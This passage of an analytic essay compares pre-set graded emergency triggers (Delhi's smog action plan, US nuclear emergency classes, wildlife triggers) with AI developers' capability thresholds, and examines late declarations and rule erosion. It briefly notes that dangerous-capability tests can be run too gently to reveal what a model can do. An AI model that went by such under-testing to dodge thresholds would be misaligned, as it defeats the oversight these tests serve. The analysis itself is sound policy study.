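# Graded emergency triggers set in advance, and how well they have held under political pressure: smog alerts, nuclear emergency plans and AI capability thresholds

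## How a graded emergency trigger works

A graded emergency trigger is a rule, written before an emergency, that requires stricter actions at each higher level of danger. Delhi has one for smog, and nuclear plants in the United States have them for reactor accidents. Since 2023, several AI developers have published similar rules for dangerous abilities in their models. Setting the rule in advance lets people settle arguments about costs while the air is clean or the reactor is running normally, so that in an emergency they only need to look up what to do. It does not guarantee that they will follow the rule when the required actions are expensive.

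### The parts of the rule

A graded emergency trigger needs an indicator, such as a pollution reading, the water level in a reactor or a test score. Thresholds divide the indicator into tiers, and each tier has its own list of actions. Somebody then has to invoke a tier by declaring it in force. Even if a pollution index passes 400, for example, building sites don't have to close until a committee issues an order. A deadline limits how long the committee, plant operator or company may take to invoke a tier, and a stand-down rule fixes when the tier ends.

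### Delhi's four stages

The indicator in Delhi is the air quality index (AQI), a single number that an agency computes from the concentrations of several pollutants. In a Delhi winter the deciding pollutant is usually fine particles, or PM2.5. These are particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and monitors report them in micrograms per cubic metre of air. India's method gives each pollutant a score of its own and takes the worst score as the index. The score comes from a straight line between fixed points:

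$$I = I_{lo} + \frac{I_{hi}-I_{lo}}{B_{hi}-B_{lo}}\,(C-B_{lo})$$

Here *C* is the measured concentration, the two *B*s are the ends of the concentration band it falls in, and the two *I*s are the ends of the matching index band. India matches 121–250 micrograms of PM2.5 to an index of 301–400, so a day at 185 micrograms scores 301 + (99/129) × 64, or about 350. The current US scale would put the same air at about 260, so an AQI figure means little unless the reader knows which country's scale it uses.

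The Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP) is based on this index and covers Delhi and the surrounding National Capital Region. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), the Indian body that invokes the plan, reviews it every year. The table lists the four stages and typical actions for each, from CAQM's *Implementation of the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP)* (2025), the order of 21 November 2025.

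| Stage | Delhi AQI | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| I, "poor" | 201–300 | Enforce the ban on open burning of waste; sweep and sprinkle roads |
| II, "very poor" | 301–400 | Raise parking fees; stagger the hours of public offices |
| III, "severe" | 401–450 | Stop most dusty construction; close stone crushers and mines |
| IV, "severe +" | above 450 | Stop most trucks from entering Delhi; halt work on highways and pipelines too |

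The stages are cumulative, so measures from Stages I and II stay in force during Stage III. CAQM has since changed some of the lists of measures, but not the four AQI bands. *Revised GRAP Introduces Major Changes for Air Quality Management* (Chundawat, 2026) reports that a September 2026 revision moved the rules on inter-city buses and diesel generators from Stage II to Stage I. *BS-IV and below vehicles no more exempt from Delhi-NCR pollution curbs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the same revision ended exemptions for older goods vehicles at Stages III and IV.

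Some of the most intrusive measures in the 2025 text are optional. At Stage III the agencies must close the stone crushers, but state governments need only "take a decision" on whether offices may send half their staff home. At Stage IV state governments "may consider" closing colleges, or allowing cars out on alternate days according to their number plates. The compulsory restrictions on cars, which begin at Stage III, cover only petrol and diesel models built to older emission standards. Newer cars could therefore all still be on the road even if CAQM declared the highest stage and every agency complied in full.

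A sub-committee of CAQM declares each stage. If the government's weather and air-quality forecasters expect the index to reach a band and stay there for some time, the sub-committee is to invoke the corresponding stage in advance. If extreme weather or a one-off event pushes the index past a threshold that the forecast missed, the measures that can start immediately are to do so. The timing is not fixed in hours, but the sub-committee must "meet frequently".

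Delhi used both routes, measured readings and forecasts, in the autumn of 2026. *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR* (Mufti, 2026) reports that Stage I began on 21 October with the AQI at 244, Stage II on 2 November at 324, and Stage III on 6 November at 382, which was 19 points below the Stage III band. The forecast was for "severe" air from 7 to 9 November, and CAQM called the step "a precautionary measure" (IANS, *GRAP III imposed in Delhi-NCR amid rising pollution levels*, 2026). Stage III was early by the city's index, which is an average, but at least 26 monitoring stations were above 400 that day, one of them at 448. For people living near those stations, the declaration may not have been early.

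The plan is least specific about when to end a stage. The 2025 text sets no number for this, so the sub-committee decides from the current reading and the forecast. IANS's *CAQM revokes GRAP III in Delhi NCR, curbs on construction, demolition continue* (2026) reports that the sub-committee revoked Stage III on 17 November 2026, when the AQI had fallen to 204 and the forecast was for "poor" or "very poor" air. Stages I and II stayed in force, although 204 is barely inside the Stage I band. CAQM's January 2026 order, *Revocation of actions under Stage III* (2026), also dropped Stage III and intensified the two stages below it.

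The dates of a stage are also at best a rough guide to when its actions applied. A separate CAQM order of 30 October 2026 had already restricted dusty construction across the region a week before Stage III began, and it remained in force after Stage III ended.

### The four US nuclear classes

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations make a graded trigger a condition of running an American reactor. Every plant's emergency plan must contain a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels, as the NRC's *RG 1.101* sets out. The NRC may not issue an initial operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that the people responsible can and will protect the public in a radiological emergency.

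An emergency action level (EAL) is a plant condition or reading, fixed in advance, at which the operator must declare a given emergency class. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* groups events by their actual or possible effects and by the response they require. State and county emergency offices publish plainer descriptions of the classes for residents. The table draws on three of these: the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, Alabama's Limestone County EMA's *Emergency Classification Levels*, and Louisiana GOHSEP's *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*.

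| Class | State of the plant | Meaning for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Possible loss of some safety margin, or a security threat | No threat; staff and outside agencies pay closer attention |
| Alert | Actual or possible substantial loss of safety, with backup systems still working | No threat; the operator staffs its emergency centres in case things get worse |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely failure of functions needed to control the accident | A release is possible, but probably below the federal dose guides |
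| General emergency | Conditions have degraded far enough to threaten public safety | Protective steps are likely to begin |

Plants turn these phrases into rules a control room can apply by using NEI 99-01, a guidance document that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote and the NRC endorsed. It lists generic starting conditions, action levels, and thresholds for the three barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the closed cooling circuit, and the containment building. Under the barrier thresholds, the operator must declare an alert when the cladding or the cooling circuit is lost or threatened, a site area emergency when any two barriers are lost or threatened, and a general emergency when two are lost and the third is lost or threatened. These declarations don't require a radiation reading from outside the site.

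The NRC allows a plant's operator 15 minutes from the first indications of an emergency to classify and declare it, and another 15 to notify the state and county. State and local officials can therefore know of a general emergency half an hour after the instruments first show it. The operator must also notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration. The higher emergency classes are rare. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, lists 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing higher.

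Outside the plant, the thresholds are radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights the dose to a person by the harm it may do. One rem, the unit in older American documents, equals 10 mSv. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts the average natural background dose in Japan at 2.4 mSv a year, and the dose to most people in Fukushima Prefecture in the first year after the 2011 accident at 1 to 10 mSv.

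The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expresses its guides for evacuation and sheltering as projected doses, meaning the doses people would receive without protective action. Projected doses have to be calculated because no instrument can measure them, and the data for a good calculation don't exist in the first hours of an accident. The National Research Council therefore describes early decisions as based mainly on the plant's condition and where it seems to be heading, with environmental measurements and dose models coming in later. The EPA also considered harm from the response itself, on the principle that the risk from an evacuation should not exceed the risk from the dose it avoids.

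### Forecast, measurement, plant state and judgement

The two examples between them contain four kinds of trigger, and each kind is open to a different sort of argument on the day.

A forecast lets officials act before the harm occurs. That is the main reason to use one for smog, since stopping construction after the air has turned severe doesn't undo what people have already breathed. But forecasts cause false alarms, and an official who doesn't want to act can always hope the forecast is wrong. A measurement is harder to dispute, but it comes late, and somebody has to choose which one counts, such as Delhi's average or the reading at its worst station.

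The state of a plant falls between the two. A failed cooling system is a present fact that operators can check, and also a warning of a release that hasn't happened yet. It works as a warning only because engineers have already studied which failures lead to which accidents, so there is no equally good sign for kinds of accident that nobody foresaw.

All of these rules leave some room for judgement. Under GRAP, officials must judge whether high readings are "likely to sustain", and CAQM can make exceptions at any stage. At American nuclear plants, the person in charge of the emergency can declare an emergency class even when no listed reading requires it. Off site, NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* notes that state officials may extend protective actions beyond the planned zones. Judgement lets officials respond to situations the drafters left out, but it is also where reluctance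 to act can most easily pass for a technical opinion.

AI capability thresholds are the same kind of rule, with test results as the indicator. A developer publishes a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, an early example, which names a level of dangerous ability at which the developer will require stronger safeguards or stop. The ability might be giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. The developer tests each new model and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the response may be tighter security against theft of the model, limits on its use, or a delayed release. A nuclear operator also declares its own emergencies, but the law requires it to have a scheme and a regulator approves it, whereas a company that adopts a framework voluntarily writes the threshold,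 runs the test, announces the result and bears the consequences. Test results are also less definite than a nuclear plant's readings, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try, and a model that fails a test one month may pass it the next with better tools.

### Four ways to fail

A late or missing invocation occurs when the indicator reaches the threshold but the declaration comes late or never. Delhi may have had a minor case in autumn 2026. By Mufti's figures, the AQI passed 300 on 28 October and reached 344 on the 29th, well inside the Stage II band, but CAQM invoked Stage II only on 2 November. In between, the index had dropped to 117. CAQM could defend the wait by citing the condition that high levels be likely to last, while a critic could cite the clause about acting at once when the index breaches a threshold. The dates and readings establish that there was a gap,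 but not whether it broke the rule.

Non-execution occurs when a tier has been declared but the listed actions don't happen. The risk grows with the number of people a plan has to pass through, and CAQM addressed its November 2025 order to 140 officials and managers, from state chief secretaries to the engineers of individual power stations. Even a complete list of declarations doesn't reveal this failure. Detecting it takes inspections, traffic counts or visits to building sites.

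Measurement manipulation means altering, avoiding or steering a reading so that the threshold appears not to have been reached. Someone can falsify a logged value. They can also avoid recording a false number by switching off a monitor on a bad day, wetting the road beside it, or testing an AI model too gently to reveal what it can do. When manipulation succeeds, the official record shows no threshold crossed and no declaration due, so the rule appears to have worked perfectly.

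Rule revision is the rewriting of the threshold, the action list or the duty to act. It belongs among the failures because the simplest way to avoid breaking a burdensome rule is to change it first, but some revisions are clearly improvements. In November 2025, when Stage III had been in force in Delhi for ten days, CAQM rewrote the plan with immediate effect after two hearings in India's Supreme Court. It moved staggered office hours from Stage III to Stage II, and the option of half-staffed offices from Stage IV to Stage III, so that both would come sooner. This made the rules stricter in the middle of an emergency. The change to the generator rules in September 2026 was more routine. According to Chundawat, a CAQM member explained that those rules already applied all year, so it made no sense to tie them to a later stage.

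Counting revisions is not much use unless we also know whether each one made the plan stricter or looser, and that isn't always obvious. An agency can lower a threshold, so that the alert starts sooner, and in the same document change "shall" to "may", so that the response becomes optional.

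## Why officials hesitate at a threshold they set themselves

Even officials who are neither weak nor corrupt may balk at a threshold they set in good faith. Their goals may not have changed, but when the threshold is reached, acting can look like the worse choice. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to inflation and taxes, and part of their explanation also applies to emergencies. Another, simpler reason for hesitation concerns who gets blamed for a false alarm.

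### Plans that are best only in advance

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would like nobody to build. The government announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when it was announced is no longer best once people have acted.

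The algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Take two periods. Let *S* be society's welfare, π₂ the policy in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period, with *X*₁ and *X*₂ as the functions that determine those choices. A government that chooses afresh in the second period picks the best π₂ given what people have already done. A government that plans everything at the start also counts the effect of π₂ on what people do in the first period, which adds a term to its calculation:

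$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The factor outside the brackets measures how much people's earlier choices depend on the policy they expect later, and if it is zero, there is no conflict.

How likely a smog plan is to be enforced probably affects how people prepare for it. A Delhi haulage firm deciding in June whether to replace its old trucks will consider how likely the city is to ban them in November. By November the firm has made its choice, and a ban can only keep some exhaust out of the air that week, at an obvious economic cost. An official who weighs only that week will ban trucks less often than the plan's designers intended, and haulage firms will have noticed by the next June. This problem, known as time inconsistency, explains hesitation only where people prepare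 for the rule. Expectations don't change the weather, and time inconsistency explains less about a reactor operator with 15 minutes to declare an emergency.

### Rules against discretion

Milton Friedman had already argued for binding policymakers to fixed rules, because governments didn't know how soon or how strongly their actions would work. The weakness of such arguments, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, was that discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, since a central bank could always choose to do what a good rule would require.

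Kydland and Prescott removed that objection. In their model, policymakers understand the economy and share the public's aims, yet discretion still produces worse results. They wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes how surprising this was, because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

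Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and a slow process for changing them. For example, new rules from Congress might take effect only after two years. They allowed an exception for emergencies, which fits poorly with a rule that applies only in emergencies. But a delay without that exception would have blocked CAQM's tightening of Delhi's plan in November 2025. Delaying only the changes that loosen a rule would avoid that problem, provided people can agree on which changes those are.

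American land agencies adopted "adaptive management", which means adjusting a policy as results come in, and critics suspected some of them of using it to avoid firm commitments. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examined six cases in which agencies had agreed beforehand what they would do if monitoring showed a particular change. Many of these commitments were hard to enforce. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that a statement in a Bureau of Land Management land-use plan that the agency "will" monitor off-road vehicles was not a binding promise. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a Columbia River salmon plan that included triggers, objecting that the agencies could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

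Schultz and Nie found that courts are more willing to step in when an agency must monitor before it can do something it wants to do, such as sell timber. That seems the most useful lesson in their study, because an agency that wants to sell timber then has its own reason to monitor.

### What a false alarm costs the official

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker wants what society wants. Real officials also have careers. Suppose that acting costs *C*, that the danger comes with probability *p*, and that acting then averts harm *H*. If the danger doesn't come, the official takes blame *b* for the false alarm. She acts if her expected payoff is positive:

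$$pH - C - (1-p)b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C+b}{H+b}$$

With *C* = 10 and *H* = 40, an official who faces no blame acts when the danger is more than 25% likely. With *b* = 10, she acts only above 40%. She may also get credit for only half the harm she averts, because nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. In that case her effective *H* is 20, and she acts only above 67%.

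If 25% is the right probability of an emergency at which to act for society's sake, an official who acts at that threshold will raise a false alarm three times out of four. A rule that is working as intended will often look like a mistake, and the official has to answer for it.

This version leaves out the blame for missing a real danger, *m*. Including it changes the cut-off to (*C* + *b*)/(*H* + *b* + *m*). With full credit and *b* = 10, *m* has to be 30, three times the blame for a false alarm, to bring the cut-off back to 25%. With half credit, it has to be 50. Just after a disaster, officials may well face that much more blame for a missed danger than for a false alarm, but probably not after ten quiet years.

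The model predicts that an official with a higher cut-off will act later, because they will wait for more evidence. If the probability climbs by five percentage points a day, a cut-off of 40% instead of 25% delays action by three days.

It also predicts that a strict rule will produce too many readings just below the threshold and too few just above it. The rule removes the choice of whether to act, but somebody can often still influence the measurement. When a reading of 401 closes building sites and 399 doesn't, lowering the reading slightly avoids the whole cost of closure.

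Finally, pressure to rewrite the rule should peak soon after its first costly use. Firms have little reason to lobby while *C* is only a guess, but they have more once they have paid it, and if the danger never came, the official has also been blamed. Such pressure could explain changes like Beijing's revision of its red alert or Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment. But the first use is also when people learn most about whether the threshold was well chosen, so a revision soon afterwards could also be an honest correction.

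### Deer and gas wells in Wyoming

At the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, monitoring reached a threshold and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) responded. Mule deer spend the winter there on a plateau called the Mesa. In 2008 the BLM permitted 4,399 more wells and lifted its restrictions on winter drilling in exchange for protective measures, and it set triggers for wildlife, High Country News reported. The deer trigger, in the agency's *Wildlife Monitoring and Mitigation Matrix*, was a 15% change in the Mesa herd compared with the larger Sublette herd. The agency then had to select its responses in the order listed. The fourth and last was only to "recommend, for consideration by Operators and BLM" changes to the layout or pace of drilling, as quoted in the University of Colorado at Boulder's *Mitigation planning following monitoring*.

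In the winter of 2009–10 the Mesa herd was 27% below its baseline while the Sublette herd was 2% above, according to Gold (2021), in *Pinedale Anticline Project Area 2020 Annual Mule Deer Update*. In February 2011 the BLM proposed fertilising, thinning and reseeding the vegetation, much as it had been doing already. Its field manager promised not to stop winter drilling until the agency had thoroughly tested every other treatment. Wildlife advocates called this a failure of the plan, but it looks to me like something the plan allowed, since its drafters had put the expensive step last and made it optional. In the model's terms, they had kept *C* low, which makes a trigger easy for officials to honour but may also make it useless.

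A single reading near a threshold can prove little, so detecting manipulation takes many readings. A later count is an example. Sawyer and Nielson (2016), in *Mule Deer Monitoring in the Pinedale Anticline Project Area*, put the Sublette herd at 29,976 for 2015–16. On that figure the Mesa herd had fallen 18% behind, but the column for whether it had exceeded the threshold was blank. Gold's table has 28,976, a relative change of −14%, and "NO" for whether the threshold was exceeded. The one-digit difference moved the reading across the threshold. It was most likely a typing error, because the 2016 report's overview gives the Sublette herd's growth as 19%, which fits the smaller number much better.

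### When holding firm is the mistake

People usually set a threshold before they have seen the emergency, so some thresholds will be wrong, and holding to a bad one is also a failure. The Pinedale trigger compared the Mesa deer herd with the Sublette herd. As Sawyer and Nielson pointed out, the Sublette herd includes the Mesa herd, so any harm from the gas wells lowers both numbers and shrinks the gap that sets off the trigger. In 2013–14 the Mesa herd was 16% below its baseline and the Sublette herd was 5% below, and the 11-point difference was too small to set off the trigger. Deer numbers on a nearby winter range without gas wells showed no significant trend over ten years. The 2008 text allowed the parties to agree on a different reference area, yet Gold's figures for 2019–20 still used the Sublette herd.

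They updated the reference herd's baseline from 27,254 to 24,165 after the state changed its population model. With the old figure, the Sublette herd would have appeared to be down 16% in 2013–14, and the Mesa herd would have shown no relative decline.

Managers of Kruger National Park in South Africa routinely revise their thresholds. They once tried to keep the park in a supposed ideal balance by culling animals and building dams, until ecologists came to see that healthy ecosystems vary. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* (Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn, 2025) describes the newer "thresholds of potential concern", upper and lower limits for ecological indicators that staff monitor, audit and revise. Williams and Brown (2018) argue more generally that learning about the decision rule matters at least as much as learning about what it governs.

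Waiting can also be the right choice. Brown, Tambyah and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, studied when to take the last wild population of a species into captivity. In 1924 Australian scientists tried to capture the last 14 known toolache wallabies and accidentally killed 10. On Christmas Island, by contrast, captive breeding of the pipistrelle, a declining bat, was under discussion by 2006, but further research delayed it until July 2009, when nobody could find a bat to catch.

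Under Brown and colleagues' method, managers weigh the risk that capture will fail against what they could learn by waiting another year. In the model, managers first give ordinary protection an even chance of working in its first year, then lower that to one in five after three failed years. The right time to act therefore depends on the record of failures as well as on how many animals remain. Brown and colleagues still want managers to work out the trigger in advance, partly because that makes it harder to give in to political pressure. It seems a sensible compromise for officials to commit to a way of deciding and let the threshold change, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell when officials have broken the commitment.

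### Telling learning from erosion

Since honest correction and retreat can produce the same edit to a rule, it takes several tests to tell them apart.

| Test | Closer to learning | Closer to erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At a review scheduled in advance | As the threshold approaches, or just after a costly use |
| Direction | Some changes tighten the rule | Every change loosens it |
| Who decided | People who don't bear the cost of acting, after outside comment | People who bear that cost, on their own |
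| Reasons | Evidence that the drafters didn't have | A cost that they knew about |
| Replacement | A different duty of equal strength | An option, a promise to report, or nothing |

I would give timing the least weight, because both explanations predict a change after the first use. The direction of a single revision is weak evidence, since the threshold may really have been too sensitive, but the direction of a series of revisions is stronger evidence. The last two tests, reasons and replacement, are the most useful. The test for reasons is whether the drafters could have made the same argument on the day they wrote the rule. The test for replacement is a comparison of the old and new texts, which anyone can make.

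In January 2011, after the Pinedale deer trigger had already been reached, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) dropped several other wildlife measures from the matrix, including one for how far mule deer stay from development. The timing looks bad, and the change did not make any of the measures stricter. The agency made the decision itself, though it did so after a University of Wyoming review and a public comment period. According to the agency's *BLM Pinedale Field Office implements Anticline Adaptive Management* (2011), its advisory group never commented as a body because there was no time to give notice of a meeting.

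The agency's reasons for dropping the measures were mixed. For sage-grouse nesting, it cited new evidence from recent research. For deer avoidance, it said that a change in the measure didn't trigger any action by itself. That reason concerned the matrix rather than deer, and the agency could have dealt with it by attaching an action. The agency didn't replace the measures with any new duty, but it kept collecting most of the data and kept the 15% trigger. This was a small loosening, less serious than the optional fourth response, which had been in the plan from the start.

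## How often smog alerts were declared when the threshold was reached

Delhi is a good place to check whether officials wait longer than their own rules intend, because CAQM puts every declaration in a dated order and the Central Pollution Control Board publishes the AQI daily. Since 2024, CAQM has mostly declared a stage after the air had already reached that stage's threshold. How late it was depends on which threshold is used, because India's Supreme Court added a second set in December 2024.

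### From readings to forecasts, and part of the way back

After the smog of November 2016, the Supreme Court pressed the government for an emergency plan, and the environment ministry issued GRAP in January 2017. EPCA, an older pollution authority, ran it until CAQM took over in 2021. Down To Earth's *Revised GRAP from October 1* (2024) counts the September 2024 text as the eighth version. CAQM revised the plan again in December 2024, November 2025 and September 2026.

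The most relevant revisions changed when authorities act. At first they acted only after particle concentrations reached a threshold. The 2022 revision allowed them to impose restrictions up to three days ahead based on a forecast, NDTV (2022) reported. In July 2023, CAQM's *Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP) for NCR* (2023) required officials to invoke Stages II, III and IV "at least three days in advance" of the AQI reaching the projected level.

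That wording lasted 14 months. The September 2024 text, CAQM's *Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP) for NCR* (2024), required officials to act "in advance" without saying how many days, and only if the higher levels were likely to last, "say 3 days or more". Three days had been the notice CAQM had to give, and it became how long CAQM had to expect the bad air to last. The November 2025 text drops the number and requires only that high levels be likely to last for a "longer period". But it extends the duty to Stage I and includes the clause about acting at once when the AQI passes a threshold that the forecast missed.

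Late declarations are harder to prove under the 2025 wording than under the 2023 wording. The dates alone used to be enough, but now a critic has to show what officials expected the weather to do. The change seems to weaken the rule by replacing a firm duty with a vaguer one, but it could also reflect learning, because the forecasts were far from accurate enough to support three days' notice.

The firm wording doesn't seem to have worked while it lasted, either. In *How Well can Delhi Predict Air Quality?*, a study for the Delhi think tank CEEW, Ignatious and Rafiuddin (2025) found that CAQM imposed Stages III and IV in response to observed readings rather than forecasts in both winters they examined, including 2023–24, when the three-day rule was in force.

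### Forty hours in November 2024

The air turned severe less than two months after the September 2024 text came out. At a Supreme Court hearing on 18 November, the lawyer appointed to assist the court said the AQI had passed 400 on the 12th. CAQM's lawyer put it at 418 at 4 pm on the 13th, according to LiveLaw (2024), a legal news site. CAQM's sub-committee met that day but did not bring Stage III into force immediately.

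The next afternoon the index stood at 424, according to the order invoking Stage III (CAQM, 2024). Stage III took effect at 8 am on 15 November, according to *Stage III of GRAP invokes in Delhi to fight pollution* (2024), a report from the state broadcaster News On AIR. That was 40 hours after the reading of 418. The court's order gives the start as the 14th, so the judges may have been angry about a shorter delay than the real one.

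Stage IV came faster. The AQI passed 450 at 6 pm on 17 November, and the stage took effect the next morning.

CAQM said it delayed Stage III because forecasters expected the air to improve. Even on the 14th, with the index at 424, they forecast the upper end of "very poor", one band lower. Justice Oka replied that if the air did improve, CAQM could go back to Stage II. The Supreme Court of India (2024) called waiting "an entirely wrong approach" and held that CAQM had a duty to start Stages III and IV in anticipation of the index reaching the threshold.

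CAQM had some basis for not acting. Its September text made action conditional on bad air lasting about three days, and the forecast was that it wouldn't. The court relied instead on its own October 2018 order, which had told EPCA to take pre-emptive steps without keeping strictly to the plan's stages. That may settle the legal question. In judging whether to act, however, CAQM gave a forecast more weight than a measurement that already showed severe air, even though the same forecasting system had missed nearly every severe day of the previous winter.

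Oka's point about going back to Stage II is strong where a measure is easy to reverse, but weaker for a building site that has to send its workers home and call them back. Sahbaz, Sant and Patra (2026), in *How can GRAP deliver more sustained improvement in air quality?*, also for CEEW, complain that CAQM imposed Stage III six times in 2025 and often lifted it when the air improved, which left builders, schools and enforcement agencies unsure what to expect.

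The court also took away CAQM's power to decide when to end Stage IV, ordering that it continue until further orders even if the AQI fell below 450. The judges told state governments to set up monitoring teams, and suggested that CAQM should perhaps leave nothing in Stages III and IV to the discretion of governments or local authorities. The November 2025 text still leaves them a good deal of discretion. The judges postponed deciding whose data should count as the official AQI.

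### The court's lower thresholds

By 5 December the index had been below 300 for four days, and CAQM asked to decide the stages for itself again. The judges accepted that they would have to allow this at some point. They let CAQM relax the restrictions on conditions that LiveLaw (2024) reported as the court dictated them. CAQM had to apply Stage III immediately "as a precautionary measure" if the AQI went above 350, and Stage IV if it went above 400. The court repeated these conditions on 12 and 19 December, according to an order by CAQM (2025).

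Each of the court's marks is about 50 points below the start of the corresponding band in CAQM's schedule. This safety margin replaces the forecast, because the stage for severe air begins on a measured reading while the air is still only very poor. CAQM hasn't changed the AQI bands in its schedule to match, so the same declaration can be early under the schedule but late under the court's order.

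| Stage in force or ordered | AQI readings | By CAQM's schedule | By the court's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, 15 November 2024 | 418 on the 13th, 424 on the 14th | Late | Not yet set |
| IV, 18 November 2024 | Above 450 at 6 pm on the 17th | Late by one night | Not yet set |
| III, 3 January 2025 | 350 in the morning, 371 at 4 pm | Early | Same day |
| III, 11 November 2025 | 362 on the 10th, 425 on the 11th | Same day | A day late, with Stage IV due |
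| III, 6 November 2026 | 382 | Early | Already past 350 |

The 2026 case is the hardest to classify. Manasvi (2026), in *CAQM imposes strict pollution curbs in Delhi as air quality worsens*, dates the reading of 382 to 5 November, the day before the declaration, while Mufti dates it to the 6th. CAQM announced Stage III "as a precautionary measure", a phrase the court had also used for action above 350. So CAQM may have been acting early on a forecast or applying the court's rule, perhaps a day late. It is also unclear whether the court's thresholds still bind CAQM. According to Business Today's *Delhi air pollution* (2025), the court approved the stricter schedule in November 2025. That schedule kept the old bands.

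### Thirteen out of seventeen

In *Delhi brought GRAP reactively after AQI crossed limit* (2026), the Indian news site ThePrint compared CAQM's orders from January 2025 to January 2026 with the AQI. It found that CAQM had imposed one of the four stages 17 times, 13 of them after the AQI had reached that stage's threshold. Stage III was in force for 53 days and Stage IV for 15, including 11 days in a row in December 2025.

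It is less clear which threshold ThePrint used. The article attributes the 350 mark for Stage III to CAQM's guidelines, although it comes from the court, and both of its worked examples apply the court's marks. In one, CAQM ordered Stage III on the evening of 3 January 2025 after a reading of 371. ThePrint presents this order as late, although the reading was 30 points below the Stage III mark in CAQM's schedule. If the whole count used the court's marks, CAQM's schedule would give a count below 13.

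Sahbaz and colleagues repeat the count but make a stronger claim, that the AQI was "well past" the threshold on all 13 occasions. ThePrint reported only that the index had already reached the threshold, and on 3 January it was hardly well past it. Sahbaz and colleagues add that CAQM often invoked Stage II only at 350 or above, although the Stage II band starts at 301.

When an unforeseen episode pushes the AQI over the threshold, the November 2025 text requires immediate action, so an order issued after the crossing isn't always a breach. In a tally like ThePrint's, a declaration counts as late whether it came three hours or three days after the crossing, though only the longer delay would suggest reluctance.

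The tally also starts from declarations, so it misses any threshold crossing that no declaration followed. In late October 2026, for example, readings rose above 300, but CAQM did not declare Stage II until the second crossing five days later, on 2 November. A count of orders would include that declaration but miss the first crossing. Finding such cases requires checking how CAQM responded to each crossing in the daily readings.

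Even so, if a plan tells officials to act in advance, most declarations should come in advance, but by ThePrint's count at most four of the 17 did. Together with Ignatious and Rafiuddin's finding for the two earlier winters, this shows that CAQM normally made declarations after the threshold was reached, though it doesn't show why.

### What the forecasters could see

One possible reason is that CAQM had no warning to act on. Ignatious and Rafiuddin compared one-day-ahead forecasts from the government's early warning system for Delhi with the official AQI. The system predicted at least 90% of days above 300 in both winters, but it was less reliable at predicting days above 400, which call for Stages III and IV.

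| Days with AQI above 400 | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe days that occurred | 15 | 14 |
| Severe days forecast correctly | 1 | 5 |
| Share of "severe" forecasts that were wrong | 91% | 37.5% |

The last row works out to 10 false alarms in 11 "severe" forecasts in the first winter and three in eight in the second. These forecasts were made one day ahead. The July 2023 rule required three days' notice, and forecasts that far ahead are unlikely to be more accurate.

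Sahbaz and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that CAQM should act on the forecasts because they are 84–91% accurate. The 91% is Ignatious and Rafiuddin's figure for severe days in 2024–25, and it is the share of all days that the system classified correctly, whether severe or not. Because most days were not severe, predicting "not severe" every day that winter would have been about 90% accurate. In 2023–24, the same prediction would have been 89% accurate, compared with the system's 83%.

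The forecasts tended to be too low, and officials could have allowed for this. In 2024–25 the main model predicted an average of 149 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, while the monitors showed 175. An agency that knows its model underestimates pollution can treat a forecast of 370 as a warning of 400. The court's marks do something similar with measured readings, which has the advantage of not relying on a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

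The hesitant official in the previous section's model acts on a forecast only if its chance of being right is above 25%, or above 40% if false alarms bring blame. In 2023–24 "severe" forecasts came true 9% of the time, so the official would have been right to ignore them in either case. In 2024–25 they came true 62.5% of the time, which is above both cut-offs. Weak forecasts are therefore a good excuse for inaction in the first winter, but a poor one for not acting on the "severe" forecasts of the second. They are still an excuse for inaction on the nine severe days in the second winter that the system didn't predict.

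The other possible reason is fear of a false alarm. Mukesh Khare, who models air pollution at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told ThePrint that if the government imposed Stage IV and the air then cleared, "there will be an outcry about economic loss", so authorities try to avoid false positives. His account is plausible, but he is describing officials' motives from outside.

CAQM's orders offer a little support for this. When it lifted Stage III on 22 January 2026, with the AQI at 322 and better air forecast, CAQM (2026) cited "the disruptive nature of restrictions" and the number of people they affected. In November 2024 it had also relied on a forecast of better air as a reason not to start restrictions. Until November 2026 there is much less sign that it relied on forecasts of worse air to start them early. If officials had merely distrusted the forecasts, they should have distrusted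 the encouraging ones too. But the forecasting system was better at predicting the bands below "severe", so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Declared but not carried out

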